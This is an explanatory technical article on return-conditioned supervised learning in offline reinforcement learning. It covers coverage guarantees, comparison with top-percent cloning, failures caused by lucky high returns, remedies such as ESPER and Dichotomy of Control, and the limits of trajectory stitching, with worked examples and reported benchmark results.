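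### Coverage in experiments

In 2022, Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested how coverage affects return-conditioned models, using a simulated point that moves around a plane with a goal region in the center. They trained the models on 100 random walks that drifted towards the top right, and compared three ways of assigning rewards. When the reward rose gradually as the point approached the goal, the return-conditioned models performed well, though not as well as the best value-based method. The return-conditioned models had difficulty when the reward was 1 inside the goal and 0 elsewhere.

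The third version added a ring around the goal with a reward of $-1$. A random walk that reached the goal usually spent more time in the ring, so its return was negative. The return-conditioned models never learned to earn a positive return, even though the walks contained the movements needed to reach the goal.

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) found a related pattern on HalfCheetah. It trained RvS models and commanded returns 70%, 90% and 110% of the way from random to expert performance. The scores were 85, 91 and 91 on the medium-expert data, which include many expert runs, and 43, 37 and 25 on the medium data. All three commands were well above the typical return in the medium data, and scores there fell as the commands rose. The theorem makes no prediction for returns the data don't cover, so these results show how one network extrapolates and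 do not confirm the bound.

### Comparison with top-percent cloning

Top-percent cloning has almost the same guarantee. Suppose it keeps the best fraction $\rho$ of the trajectories, and let $g_\rho$ be the lowest return among them. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the ideal clone's average return falls short of $g_\rho$ by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_\rho} + 2\right)H^2,$$

where $\alpha_\rho$ now measures coverage of returns at or above the cut-off. The clone needs to know the rewards received so far, which RCSL tracks through its falling command. Coverage is easier to satisfy for cloning, since a run counts if it reaches the cut-off, whereas RCSL needs runs that earned exactly the commanded return.

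The methods differ more in how they use data. Cloning trains on only $\rho N$ trajectories, while RCSL trains on all $N$. If an excellent run occurs once in $10^{10}$ attempts, cloning it means discarding nearly all the data, but RCSL may still learn something from the other runs. For example, a robot that drops a cup may have reached for it correctly, and a network that shares its parameters across returns could use that part of the run when conditioned on a high return.

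However, the bounds that Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove do not establish this advantage. In these bounds, the error from limited data is multiplied by $1/\alpha$ for RCSL but only by $(1/\rho)^{1/4}$ for cloning. If both $\alpha$ and $\rho$ are 1 percent, the factors are 100 and about 3.2. The factors differ because the clone's training error is measured on the good runs alone, while RCSL's is averaged over good and bad runs.

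Russo strengthens the case for filtering in deterministic environments. There, a policy that perfectly imitates the successful runs visits the same states as those runs, and equally often. A clone with low error on those runs therefore has a success rate close to that of ideal success conditioning, with no penalty for reaching unfamiliar states.

RCSL also has a harder function to learn than a clone does, because it needs an action distribution for every combination of state and return, not just for each state. This may require a larger set of candidate policies and therefore more data. Any net benefit must come from similarities between high-return and low-return behavior, which these worst-case bounds do not capture.

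Early experiments gave some support to RCSL. In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that the Decision Transformer beat every version of top-percent cloning on most of their Atari games, where they had relatively little data. On D4RL, where data were plentiful, cloning the right percentage of top trajectories could match or beat other offline methods. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) reported that the Decision Transformer was much better than CQL and behavior cloning when data were poor and rewards sparse, but the behavior cloning used all the trajectories, not just the best ones.

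Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, repeated the comparison with filtered data. On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, they moved each trajectory's total reward to its last step and trained a small feedforward network to imitate the top 10 percent of trajectories. The network's average score was 78.22, compared with 75.39 for the Decision Transformer, and it scored higher on seven of the datasets. It also had about half as many parameters and trained in about a third of the time.

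Most of the clone's lead came from one dataset, Hopper medium-replay, where it scored 93.53 to the transformer's 71.59. Across the other eight datasets, the two methods' averages were within half a point. Moving the reward to the end keeps the return-to-go constant until the final step. As Omori and colleagues point out, the return input then does little more than mark a trajectory as good or bad, as filtering does. Their experiment did not cover tasks with rewards throughout the run, where the return-to-go carries more information.

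They also trained a Decision Transformer on only the filtered trajectories, which directly tests whether low-return data help. Its D4RL average was 72.90, about 2.5 points lower than with all the data, but about two-thirds of that difference came from HalfCheetah medium-expert, where the filtered model's results varied widely between training runs. On two robot-arm tasks in which fewer than one recorded run in five succeeded, however, the transformer did better without the failed runs, averaging a 91 percent success rate when trained only on the successes and 86 percent when trained on everything.

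## When high returns in the data were luck

The guarantee for return conditioning assumes that actions have nearly predictable results. When results depend more on chance, the best return in the training data can be higher than any policy earns on average, and a model conditioned on that return imitates the lucky runs.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues begin with a problem that has only one action, which gives a return of 1 with a small probability $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a log of 50 runs almost certainly contains a return of 1, yet every policy averages 0.1. More data cannot close this gap, because the best recorded return never falls as the log grows and the achievable average stays at 0.1.

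### Two worked examples

When the model can choose between two actions, luck can also lead it to choose the worse one. Suppose one action always returns 0.9, while the other is a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The behavior policy takes each half the time. Every run that returned 1 took the gamble, so the Bayes formula gives the safe action a probability of 0.5 × 0 ÷ 0.05 = 0. With a command of 1, the model always gambles and averages 0.1. A command of 0.9 would fix this, but the user would need to know to ask for less than the best return in the data.

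In the second example, no command fixes the problem. The better action has a 90% chance of returning 1, but the behavior policy takes it only 10% of the time. Otherwise, the policy takes the worse action, which has a 10% chance of returning 1. In 100 typical runs, the policy takes the better action 10 times and the worse action 90 times, and each action returns 1 nine times. The successful runs are evenly split between the two actions, so a model given a command of 1 chooses the better action only half the time.

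| Example | Command | Probability of the better action | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 0.9 against a gamble | 1 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sure 0.9 against a gamble | 0.9 | 100% | 0.9 |
| Better action rare in the data | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Better action rare in the data | 0 | 1.2% | 0.11 |

The best possible average is 0.9 in both examples. In the second, 0 and 1 are the only returns that occur, so the formula is undefined for any other command. A value-based learner handles this case because it averages each action's results separately and compares 9/10 with 9/90.

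Top-percent cloning has the same weakness. In the second example, a clone of the successful runs also splits evenly between the actions. In the first, a clone of all the runs that returned at least 0.9 takes the gamble one time in eleven and averages 0.83. If the cut-off is raised to keep only returns of 1, the clone is trained only on runs that gambled.

These results are compatible with Russo's proof that conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. In the second example, the success rate rises from 0.18 under the behavior policy to 0.5. In the first, a command of 1 doubles the chance of a return of 1, from 5 to 10 percent, but the average return falls from 0.5 to 0.1 because a return of 0.9 counts as a failure. Russo warns that defining success by a return threshold can increase the improvement but may conflict with the true objective.

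Russo also offers a way to predict the improvement without new trials. The relative gain given by Russo's variance formula also equals the size of the change from the behavior policy to the conditioned policy $\pi$, measured as

$$\sum_a \beta(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)^2.$$

For the second example, this measure is 1.78, which matches the rise from 0.18 to 0.5. If luck affects the return far more than the actions do, conditioning hardly changes the policy, and the designer can see that it has achieved little. But the measure tracks only the chance of whatever counts as success. For the first example it equals 1, which correctly predicts that the chance of a return of 1 will double but does not show that the average return will fall.

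### Why imitation does not repeat the luck

The proof for deterministic problems relied on terms that canceled from one step to the next. To see what chance changes, write $h_t$ for everything observed up to step $t$, including the current state. Among the recorded runs with return $g$, the probability of a particular run is

$$\prod_t P_\beta(a_t \mid h_t, g)\; P_\beta(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, g).$$

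An ideal model with access to the history reproduces the first factor, the choice of action. The environment determines the second, regardless of the command. In the first example, the gamble succeeded in every run that returned 1, but it succeeds only one time in ten when the model takes it.

Both factors would carry over if the model's input contained no information about how later chance events turned out. Returns usually do contain this information, so the remedies replace them with another label. Chance events before a choice are harmless because the model receives their results before acting.

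### ESPER: labeling runs with an average

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate the problem with a gambling environment. The agent chooses once among three actions, and the behavior policy takes each a third of the time. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average, and one of them pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Among the runs that returned 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took this gamble. A model with a command of 1 does the same and averages

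$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17.$$

Their remedy, ESPER (short for "environment-stochasticity-independent representations"), sorts the runs into groups and labels each run with its group's average return. If each group contains the runs that took the same action, the gamble above gets the label −2.5 whether it won or lost, and only the safe action gets the label 1. The same grouping would solve both of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, where the labels would be 0.9 and 0.1.

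In larger problems, ESPER has to learn the groups. One network assigns each trajectory to a group $c$, and a second network tries to predict the next state from the history, the action and the group. If the group helps with this prediction, it contains information about chance. The first network therefore trains to make the prediction worse while keeping the recorded actions easy to predict. In symbols, it minimizes

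$$-w_1 \log p(a_t \mid s_t, c) + w_2 \log p(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, c),$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ set the balance. Without the first term, a single group for all the runs would be a solution. A further network then estimates the average return of each group, and an ordinary return-conditioned model trains on those estimates.

Paster and colleagues prove that a model reliably achieves a goal if and only if, once the history and action are known, learning that the run met the goal would not change the odds of the next state. The proof assumes unlimited data and a perfectly fitted policy.

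A 2022 paper compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and the value-based method CQL. In its version of Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it fails to block in the rightmost column one time in five. Half the data came from a near-optimal player and half from a player that always used that column to exploit the mistake when it occurred. In 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, the agent earned a reward of 1 for building a 128 tile. The highest possible average return is 1 in all three tasks.

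| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 (disputed) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's results table lists a score of 0.80 for the Decision Transformer at Connect Four, but its text gives a maximum of 0.2, a win rate of 60 percent. The lower figure is more plausible because a return-conditioned feedforward network scored 0.24. The 2048 results also show that the problem is not a shortage of data. Training on all 5 million frames instead of 5 percent of the log did not change the return-conditioned model's performance, but it moved ESPER's results closer to the commanded returns.

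ESPER loses little performance in deterministic environments, where the next state is already predictable and each run can therefore have its own group and keep its original return. On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, ESPER averaged 64.2 and the Decision Transformer 62.7. Paster and colleagues point out that the standard benchmarks, including D4RL locomotion and Atari, are deterministic or nearly so. Good scores on them are therefore poor evidence that a return-conditioned model can handle chance.

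ESPER depends on a reasonably accurate model of how states change. It also trains two networks against each other, which is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and may produce different groups in different runs. In the gambling task, agents performed worse when their groups still helped the second network predict the next state.

### Dichotomy of Control

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, state the separation between choice and chance as an explicit constraint. An encoder network summarizes each recorded run as a label $z$, a list of numbers instead of a return. The policy learns to predict actions from the history and $z$, subject to

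$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0.$$

MI is *mutual information*, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The constraints let $z$ describe which actions the run contained, but $z$ must not help predict a reward or next state once the history and action are known. ESPER's penalty covers only the next state, so it does not account for randomness in the rewards.

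In practice, networks satisfy the constraints only approximately. Yang and colleagues train another network to use $z$ to distinguish the actual reward and next state from random substitutes. They add a penalty to the training loss that increases with how well this network does.

The method draws many values of $z$ that are plausible for the starting state, estimates the average return for each with a value function $V(z)$, and runs the policy with the value of $z$ that has the highest estimate. The user therefore does not have to guess a suitable return to command, but the method needs a learned value estimate, which plain RCSL avoids.

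The guarantee is *consistency*, which means that the policy's true average return under $z$ equals $V(z)$. It requires the constraints to hold exactly, the rewards and transitions in the data to match those in the environment, and training to introduce no errors. Consistency does not imply that any of the available policies is good. For example, a label that is the same for every run satisfies the constraints exactly, but the resulting policy is a clone of the behavior policy.

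Yang and colleagues also found an error in the original ESPER theorem, which claimed that a policy without memory was enough. Their counterexample has two binary choices in a row, with all four combinations equally common. Suppose one group contains the runs 0–0 and 1–1. Each choice is 0 half the time in this group, so a policy that sees only the current state and the group chooses at random both times and often produces 0–1, which belongs to the other group. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem to require a policy with memory. Yang and colleagues' own guarantee concerns average returns, so it holds without memory if rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and action. In the counterexample, the random policy makes each choice at the right frequency and so earns the right average return.

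In 2022, Yang and colleagues ran experiments on Brandfonbrener and colleagues' second example, using several values of $\epsilon$ and 1,000 samples. Return conditioning and cloning the successful runs did not favor any action at any value of $\epsilon$, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible average return.

Dichotomy of Control also reports results on FrozenLake, a small grid on which the agent sometimes slips sideways. The data came from a trained agent whose actions were replaced with random ones 30, 50 or 70 percent of the time. At 30 percent, the Decision Transformer performed about as well as Dichotomy of Control. At 70 percent, the transformer had little advantage over behavior cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still learned reasonable policies. This is plausible because better data contain fewer lucky mistakes to imitate. On simulated bodies with added noise,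 Dichotomy of Control generally beat the Decision Transformer, most clearly on harder tasks such as Humanoid. A simpler baseline that limited all information about the future, without separating choice from chance, often helped too, but it was sensitive to the strength of the limit.

### Other drivers and opponents

Luck can also come from other people's behavior. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, study models that predict states and actions together as one sequence. Such a model does not separate the effects of its own policy from those of the world, and the resulting *optimism bias* could be dangerous in a self-driving car. For example, if risky merges in the data ended well because other drivers braked, a model given a high target return may merge as if other drivers were certain to brake. A planner that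 searches the model's predictions for high returns can make the same mistake.

Villaflor and colleagues train separate models of the policy and the world, then search for policies that perform well in several possible futures. They report that this outperforms earlier methods on simulated driving tasks. Yang and colleagues object that the learned variables describing these futures can still contain chance events the policy cannot reproduce.

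In a game, a high return may mean only that the opponent was weak. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer*, a 2024 method, replaces each return with a minimax return, the return an action would get against the opponent's most damaging replies. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that the minimax return is accurate only if the game is deterministic. If the game also involves dice or random tiles, the return has to account for both chance and the opponent.

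### How removing luck changes the ceiling

A model trained on labels with the luck removed can still outperform the best policy in its data. Suppose a coin toss opens either a left or a right door. One policy earns 1 behind the left door and 0 behind the right, and a second does the reverse, so each averages 0.5. A group made up of the first policy's left-door runs and the second policy's right-door runs contains both doors equally often. Being in the group is therefore independent of the coin toss, and a model trained on the group earns 1 every time. In practice, though, the groups may just correspond to the policies that supplied the data. Paster and colleagues found that in the game 2048, ESPER's estimated returns matched those policies' performance levels.

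Yang and colleagues' remedy guarantees that the model's predicted return is accurate, but that prediction still cannot exceed the return of the best recorded run. The prediction, $V(z)$, is an average over recorded runs with the label $z$, and an average cannot exceed the highest return among them.

A small log also makes it impossible to separate luck from skill. If a gamble appears once and wins, the log looks the same as it would if that action always won. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming exact probabilities, but both methods need enough similar runs to estimate them. Neither guarantee covers trajectory stitching, which Yang and colleagues list among the problems their method doesn't solve.

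## Why conditioning on returns does not join partial successes

Return conditioning can miss a good course of action even in a deterministic problem with unlimited data, because it labels each recorded step with the return that followed in the same trajectory. A better continuation in another trajectory never raises that label.

In a deterministic problem, the label on step $t$ is

$$g_t = r_t + g_{t+1},$$

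where $g_{t+1}$ is what the same run went on to earn. A Bellman backup replaces $g_{t+1}$ with the value of the best action that any run took from $s_{t+1}$. Suppose the log gains a new trajectory that does very well from $s_{t+1}$. The backup can then raise the value of every recorded step that leads there, and of the steps before those. The RCSL labels on the same steps do not change. In the S–M–N–T example, the run that earned 10 from M left the label on the move from S to M at 4. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, describes return-conditioned models as imitating the beginnings of trajectories, which makes it hard for them to assemble good fragments that never appeared together.

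RCSL pools some information across trajectories. The model learns the whole distribution of returns that followed an action in a given state, so it associates the action with a high return if any run took it and then continued well. As with the warehouse robot, a long enough log from a single policy without memory contains every combination of its actions. But when different sources supplied different parts of the data, some combinations never occur.

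### A counterexample with three states

Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a problem in which no amount of data helps. It has three states and two steps, and two separate processes supply the runs:

| Process | Start | First move | Second move | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, half of its runs | $s_0$ | to $s_2$ | bad action | 0 |
| 1, the other half | $s_0$ | away from $s_2$ | earns nothing | 0 |
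| 2, all of its runs | $s_1$ | to $s_2$ | good action | 1 |

The trained model starts from $s_0$. The best it can do is move to $s_2$ and take the good action, which earns 1. Each step appears in the data, but no run contains both. Value-based learning can still find this path. The good action at $s_2$ is worth 1, so a backup gives the move from $s_0$ to $s_2$ a value of 0 + 1 = 1, while the other move has a value of 0.

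An RCSL user can command a return of 1 or 0. No run from $s_0$ returned 1, so with that command the Bayes formula divides by zero and does not define a policy. Every run from $s_0$ returned 0, so a command of 0 excludes no runs, and the model copies process 1 and moves to $s_2$ half the time. It has earned no reward by then, so the command is still 0. With that command, the model takes the bad action at $s_2$, so its return is always 0.

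If the command is 0 at $s_0$ and then 1 at $s_2$, the model succeeds half the time, and no other pattern of commands does better. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this pattern non-standard because the command normally falls by the reward received, but here it rises without any reward. The success rate is one half because process 1 splits evenly between its two first moves. If process 1 had moved to $s_2$ in only one run out of a hundred, the success rate would be 1 percent.

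The basic rule from *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* resets the command in each state to the highest return recorded there. In this problem, it produces the commands 0 and 1 and an average return of 0.5. That is better than any recorded run from $s_0$, all of which earned nothing, but half of what a value-based learner would get.

A model that sees its whole history can do worse still. Every recorded run that reached $s_2$ from $s_0$ took the bad action there, and the good action appears only in runs that came from $s_1$. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore give the good action a probability of zero for a Decision Transformer, even under the non-standard commands. Strictly, the formula is undefined again, because no run combines that history with a return of 1, and a trained transformer's choice would depend on whether the command or the history influenced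 it more. The history doesn't affect what the model can earn from $s_2$. A model that sees only the current state can find the good action because it pools the runs of both processes at $s_2$.

Plain behavior cloning also does better here than RCSL with a command of 0. If the two processes supply equal numbers of runs, two-thirds of the visits to $s_2$ end with the good action. A clone that starts at $s_0$ reaches $s_2$ half the time, so it succeeds in a third of its attempts.

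### Two problems with the same training set

Zhou and colleagues proved two general results about stitching in deterministic problems. The data in these problems cover every action in every state, so missing actions cannot explain the failure to stitch.

Their Theorem 2 applies to every RCSL method that sees only the current state and the return-to-go. For any such method, there is a problem and a dataset for which

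$$|g^* - J(\pi, g^*)| \ge \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $g^*$ is the best achievable return and $J(\pi, g^*)$ is the average return that the model earns when $g^*$ is the command. The proof constructs two problems with different rewards that produce the same training set. Each has one state, two actions and an even number of steps. With two steps, they look like this:

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
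| Actions that pay 1 | right, then left | left, then left |
| First run | left, left (0 + 1) | left, right (1 + 0) |
| Second run | right, right (1 + 0) | right, left (0 + 1) |
| Labels at the first step | left: 1; right: 1 | left: 1; right: 1 |
| Labels at the second step | left: 1; right: 0 | left: 1; right: 0 |

The best possible return is 2 in both problems, but the correct first move is right in A and left in B. The labels are identical, so the method has to learn the same policy for both. Suppose that with a command of 2 the policy goes left first with probability $p$. Its average first reward is $1-p$ in A and $p$ in B. These add up to 1, so in at least one of the problems the average first reward is at least half a point below the best possible reward of 1.

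The individual rewards distinguish the two problems. A value-based learner trains on them directly, so it can use the fact that the first left move gave a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B. RCSL discards this information when it splits the runs into separate triples of state, return-to-go and action. A method that kept consecutive steps together could recover each reward by subtracting the next step's return-to-go from the current one, so the theorem doesn't cover models that see a history.

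The theorem limits how close a model can get to the optimum, but the model can still beat its data. Suppose the model knows which step it is on and tosses a coin for the first move. After a lucky toss it has earned 1, the command falls to 1, and the labels at the second step indicate left, which earns 1 in both problems. After an unlucky toss the command is still 2, which is outside the data, but a network that continues the trend in the labels will also go left. The model finishes with 2 or 1, so it averages 1.5, although no recorded run earned more than 1. The guaranteed loss also does not grow with the length of the problem, because the theorem's argument applies only to the first step. Over 100 steps, it is still only half a point out of 100.

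### Decision Transformers and the assumption about unseen inputs

Zhou and colleagues extend the result to Decision Transformers with any length of history. They prove in Theorem 3 that in some deterministic, fully covered problem, every Decision Transformer averages less than the best possible return when commanded to achieve it. Their problem is essentially the two-step version of Problem B, with a separate state for each step.

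A transformer that sees the history might still recover the rewards, so the proof needs an assumption about how the model responds to inputs outside its training data. Zhou and colleagues assume that it outputs a weighted mixture of its policies for recorded histories that end in the same state. At the start, the only such history is the starting state with a label of 1. Half the runs with that label went left and half went right, so the model learns to choose each direction half the time. Under the assumption, it does the same when given a command of 2, so it takes the wrong first action half the time.

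They defend the assumption by treating an unseen trajectory as an interpolation between recorded ones, so the policy should interpolate too. But a command of 2 is not between any recorded returns, because the only label at the first step is 1 and no later label is higher. The assumption also rules out applying what the model learned in one state to another, which neural networks can do because they share parameters across states.

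A very small model shows how much depends on this. Suppose the log-odds of going left at step $t$ with return-to-go $g$ are

$$b_t + w g,$$

with a separate constant $b_t$ for each step and one shared weight $w$. At the second step, a label of 1 went with left and a label of 0 with right, so training makes $w$ large and positive and sets $b_2 = -w/2$. At the first step, a label of 1 went with both actions equally often, which gives $b_1 = -w$. With a command of 2 at the first step, the log-odds are $-w + 2w = w$, so the model almost always goes left. It earns 1, the command falls to 1, and it goes left again. Its return of 2 is the optimum and twice the best recorded return.

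The same model fails on Problem A. The training set is the same as for Problem B, so the model goes left first, earns nothing, and then earns 1 at the second step. It succeeded on Problem B only because the action associated with high returns at the second step was also the better action at the first step. Many real tasks have such regularities, and a network could exploit them. Theorem 3 therefore describes models that treat each state separately, and experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks behave like them.

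### The point-mass experiments

Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran such a test in 2022 with two datasets, *stitch-easy* and *stitch-hard*. Both use the simulated point from the coverage experiments, with a reward only inside the goal region, and add a wall that limits the paths to the goal. Each contains 100 runs of 400 steps.

The stitch-easy data have two groups of runs. One starts in the area where the trained model will start and moves upwards, and the other starts on the left side and moves to the goal. A model can succeed by following the first group until the paths meet and then switching to the second. The stitch-hard data add a third group, which starts in the same area as the first but moves to the right, away from the useful path. All actions include some random noise.

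On stitch-easy, RvS, which uses only the current state, performed almost as well as the value-based methods and better than top-percent cloning. The Decision Transformer failed completely. On stitch-hard, RvS also failed, doing no better than top-percent cloning.

In the first result, the network's default behavior, rather than the high command, led RvS to make the move that made stitching possible. The network went up from the starting area because every run from that area went up. None of those runs reached the goal, so all of them had a return of 0, and a high command was outside the data there. Once the network reached the states that the second group had passed through, the high command was inside the data again and selected the actions that led to the goal.

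Stitch-hard removes this advantage. The upward and rightward runs both have a return of 0, so their labels do not favor either direction, and moving right is now the most common behavior in the starting area. This matches the three-state problem, in which a command of 0 reproduced process 1's choice between its two first moves. Tuning the command did not solve the problem either. The RvS result is the best from tests with commands of 80, 100 and 120 percent of the highest recorded return.

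Top-percent cloning probably failed on stitch-easy because it had little or no data from the area where it had to start. It kept only the top 2 or 10 percent of runs by return, and all the runs that reached the goal started on the left. RvS also trained on the zero-return runs, which were useful here.

The Decision Transformer's failure fits the argument about history. In its training data, every run that began in the starting area continued to the top of the plane, so the model reproduced that path and never switched to one that led to the goal. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried six target returns from 0 to 300 on the point-mass tasks, and the transformer's results stayed poor.

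Value-based learning did not reliably solve this problem in practice. TD3+BC, a value-based method that penalizes departures from the recorded actions, also struggled on stitch-hard. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that this penalty drew it towards the rightward runs and that unstable training may have contributed.

### Evidence from mazes and robot arms

Zhou and colleagues found similar results in 2023. In a maze they built, half the recorded runs reached the goal by a detour, and the other half covered only the first part of the direct route. The runs scored 40.7 on average, and the best scored 71.8. The Decision Transformer scored 57.2, which was better than the average run but worse than the best, and close to the 54.0 of a model trained to imitate only the top 10 percent of runs. CQL, which can in principle stitch runs together, scored only 34.8, and its results varied widely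 between training runs.

They also tested three tasks in which a simulated robot arm must complete two phases, such as opening a drawer and then grasping the object inside. Some recorded runs attempted only the first phase. The others started with that phase already complete and attempted only the second. The reward was 1 for completing the second phase and 0 otherwise. The first two columns below give approximate success rates in the data, and their product estimates how often a model would complete both phases if it performed each one only as well as the recorded runs did.

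| Task | Phase 1 in the data | Phase 2 in the data | Product | Behavior clone | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 40% | 90% | 36% | 7% | 0% |
| Closed drawer | 70% | 60% | 42% | 38% | 0% |
| Blocked drawer | 90% | 60% | 54% | 61% | 0% |

On the two drawer tasks, the clone's success rate is close to the product. It had no return input, so it must have joined the phases by default, much as RvS did on stitch-easy. The Decision Transformer never succeeded. This could be because it conditions on its history, and no run in the data continued from the first phase to the second. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of history, because the clone also used a different kind of network, a diffusion policy, which is good at representing several alternative actions at once.

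Accounts from 2026 still list stitching as a weakness of return conditioning, but they disagree about how strict the limit is. Rawat writes that RCSL cannot stitch because sequence models predict forwards and cannot combine information backwards. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) calls the difficulty inherent in return-conditioned sequence models, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says only that such models may struggle. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, since RvS did stitch on stitch-easy, although the command did not initiate the stitching. Forward prediction is not the obstacle either, because a model that predicts forwards could still choose well if each label gave the best return achievable after the step.

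### Shortest paths from random walks

The Decision Transformer paper opens with an example that seems to contradict this. The task is to find the shortest path to a goal node on a directed graph, and the agent loses 1 point per step until it gets there. The training data consist only of random walks. According to the paper, the transformer finds the optimal path from these walks without dynamic programming.

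Two features of the example make this possible, and one is the coverage that random walks provide. Suppose the shortest path takes three moves and each node has three exits. A random walk from the start has a 1 in 27 chance of following that path, and 100 walks will all miss it only about 2 percent of the time. The model then has to repeat a rare success, which the guarantee for deterministic problems already allows, so it does not need to stitch. If the path took 20 moves, the chance of a single walk following it would fall to about one in 3.5 billion.

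The other feature is the way the example sets the command. Instead of lowering a starting command by the rewards received, the model generates the largest possible return again at each node. This is the non-standard pattern from the three-state problem, and it can stitch. Consider two recorded walks:

- start → A → B → C → goal, with a return of −4
- D → A → goal, with a return of −2

With an ordinary command of −4, the model follows the first walk all the way. If it generates the highest recorded return at each node, it also begins by moving to A, since that is the only recorded move from the start. At A, however, the highest return is −1, from the second walk, so it goes directly to the goal. Its total is −2, which is better than the only recorded walk from the start. (This assumes that the model responds to the current node and ignores how it got there.)

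In a deterministic graph, this procedure never does worse than the best recorded walk from the start. After the first move of that walk, the rest of it is also in the data, so the model can always finish it. The model leaves that walk only when another walk offers a result at least as good.

It can still miss a better path, and one more walk is enough to cause this:

- start → E → F → goal, with a return of −3

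The highest recorded return at the start is now −3, so the model moves to E and finishes with −3, although the path through A would still earn −2. The model follows the same rule in the S–M–N–T example, where it moves from S to N instead of M.

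## Stitching as generalization to unseen combinations

Each training label for a return-conditioned model comes from a single run, but the network may still respond well to a state and a command that never occurred together in training. *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare et al., 2024) treats stitching as this kind of generalization.

Ghugare and colleagues work mainly with commanded goals instead of returns. A goal-conditioned model learns to predict the recorded action from the current state and a state that the same run reached later. When the model acts, the user supplies the goal. The model stitches if it can reach a goal from a start state when both appear in the data but never in the same run. Ghugare and colleagues call this *combinatorial generalization*.

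They point out that researchers also use "stitching" for the ability to find good paths that are rare in the data and the ability to keep improving a policy beyond those that collected it. Their definition excludes both and covers only connections that would be missing from a log of any length.

### Training pairs and test pairs

Suppose each run begins with a hidden context $h$, such as which operator is on duty, and follows that operator's policy $\beta_h$ to the end. The log does not record $h$. Cloning all the runs together gives a single policy,

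$$\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_h \beta_h(a \mid s)\,P(h \mid s),$$

where $P(h \mid s)$ is the share of visits to $s$ that come from context $h$. This clone visits every state as often as the operators do on average. But it chooses afresh at each step, so it can begin a run like one operator and finish it like another.

Let $p^{\pi}(g \mid s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$, starting from $s$, is in state $g$ at a randomly chosen later time, with nearer times more likely. Let $f(s,g)$ be the trained model's success rate at getting from $s$ to $g$. Combinatorial generalization is the difference

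$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p^{\beta},\; g \sim p^{\beta}(\cdot \mid s)}\big[f(s,g)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{h,\; s \sim p^{\beta_h},\; g \sim p^{\beta_h}(\cdot \mid s)}\big[f(s,g)\big].$$

The first term is test performance on pairs that the clone can connect, and the second is training performance on pairs that a single operator connects. The first minus the second is near zero for a model that stitches and clearly negative for a model that handles only familiar pairs.

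A problem with five states shows how the pairs of states connected in the training runs can differ from the pairs the clone connects. One operator always goes from state 1 through state 3 to state 4, and another goes from state 2 through state 3 to state 5. No training run goes from state 2 to state 4, but the clone goes from state 3 to state 4 half the time, so half of its runs from state 2 reach state 4.

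More data from the same operators cannot help, because the pair (2, 4) has probability zero in every run they make. The usual guarantees for supervised learning don't apply either, since they assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution. A larger network fits the recorded pairs more closely, but the training loss doesn't depend on its output for any other pair.

Ghugare and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 by training ten Decision Transformers, with goals in place of returns, on a similar five-state problem. Two simple rules fit the data perfectly. The first ignores the goal and gives the right first move from the test start. The second ignores the state and gives the move that usually preceded the test goal, which is wrong at the test start. Three transformers learned the first rule and succeeded, and seven learned the second and failed. When the operators varied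 their first move, so that a model could no longer ignore the goal, all ten failed. In a seven-state problem, the same change reduced successes from ten to zero.

The paper calls the helpful rules *spurious relations* and does not count these successes as real combinatorial generalization. The distinction is hard to draw, because any generalization relies on a regularity that holds in the new situation. RvS also relied on one when it succeeded on the stitch-easy data, where every run from its starting area happened to move in a useful direction. The experiments do show that success depended on the data having such a regularity, and nothing in the training objective ensures that the data will have one.

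### Mazes with separate regions

The D4RL mazes were a poor test of this ability. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the mazes' test pairs already occurred in the training data. The recorded agent's direction also depended largely on its location. In the top row of the smallest maze, for example, it always moved right, so a model could ignore the goal there.

They therefore collected new data in six mazes, three for a rolling ball and three for a four-legged robot. Each recorded policy traveled between random points only within its own region, which overlapped slightly with the others. The test used two to six start-goal pairs per maze, with the start and goal in different regions.

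In these 2024 experiments, both RvS and the Decision Transformer had low success rates, though not always zero. Training the transformer on 10 million steps, ten times the original amount, made little difference in the ball mazes, and adding layers made none. But the original transformer had only three layers, so this result may not extend to much larger models. Relabeling some examples with goals from other runs that passed nearby improved RvS in five of the six mazes, which suggests that the missing pairs were a large part of the problem.

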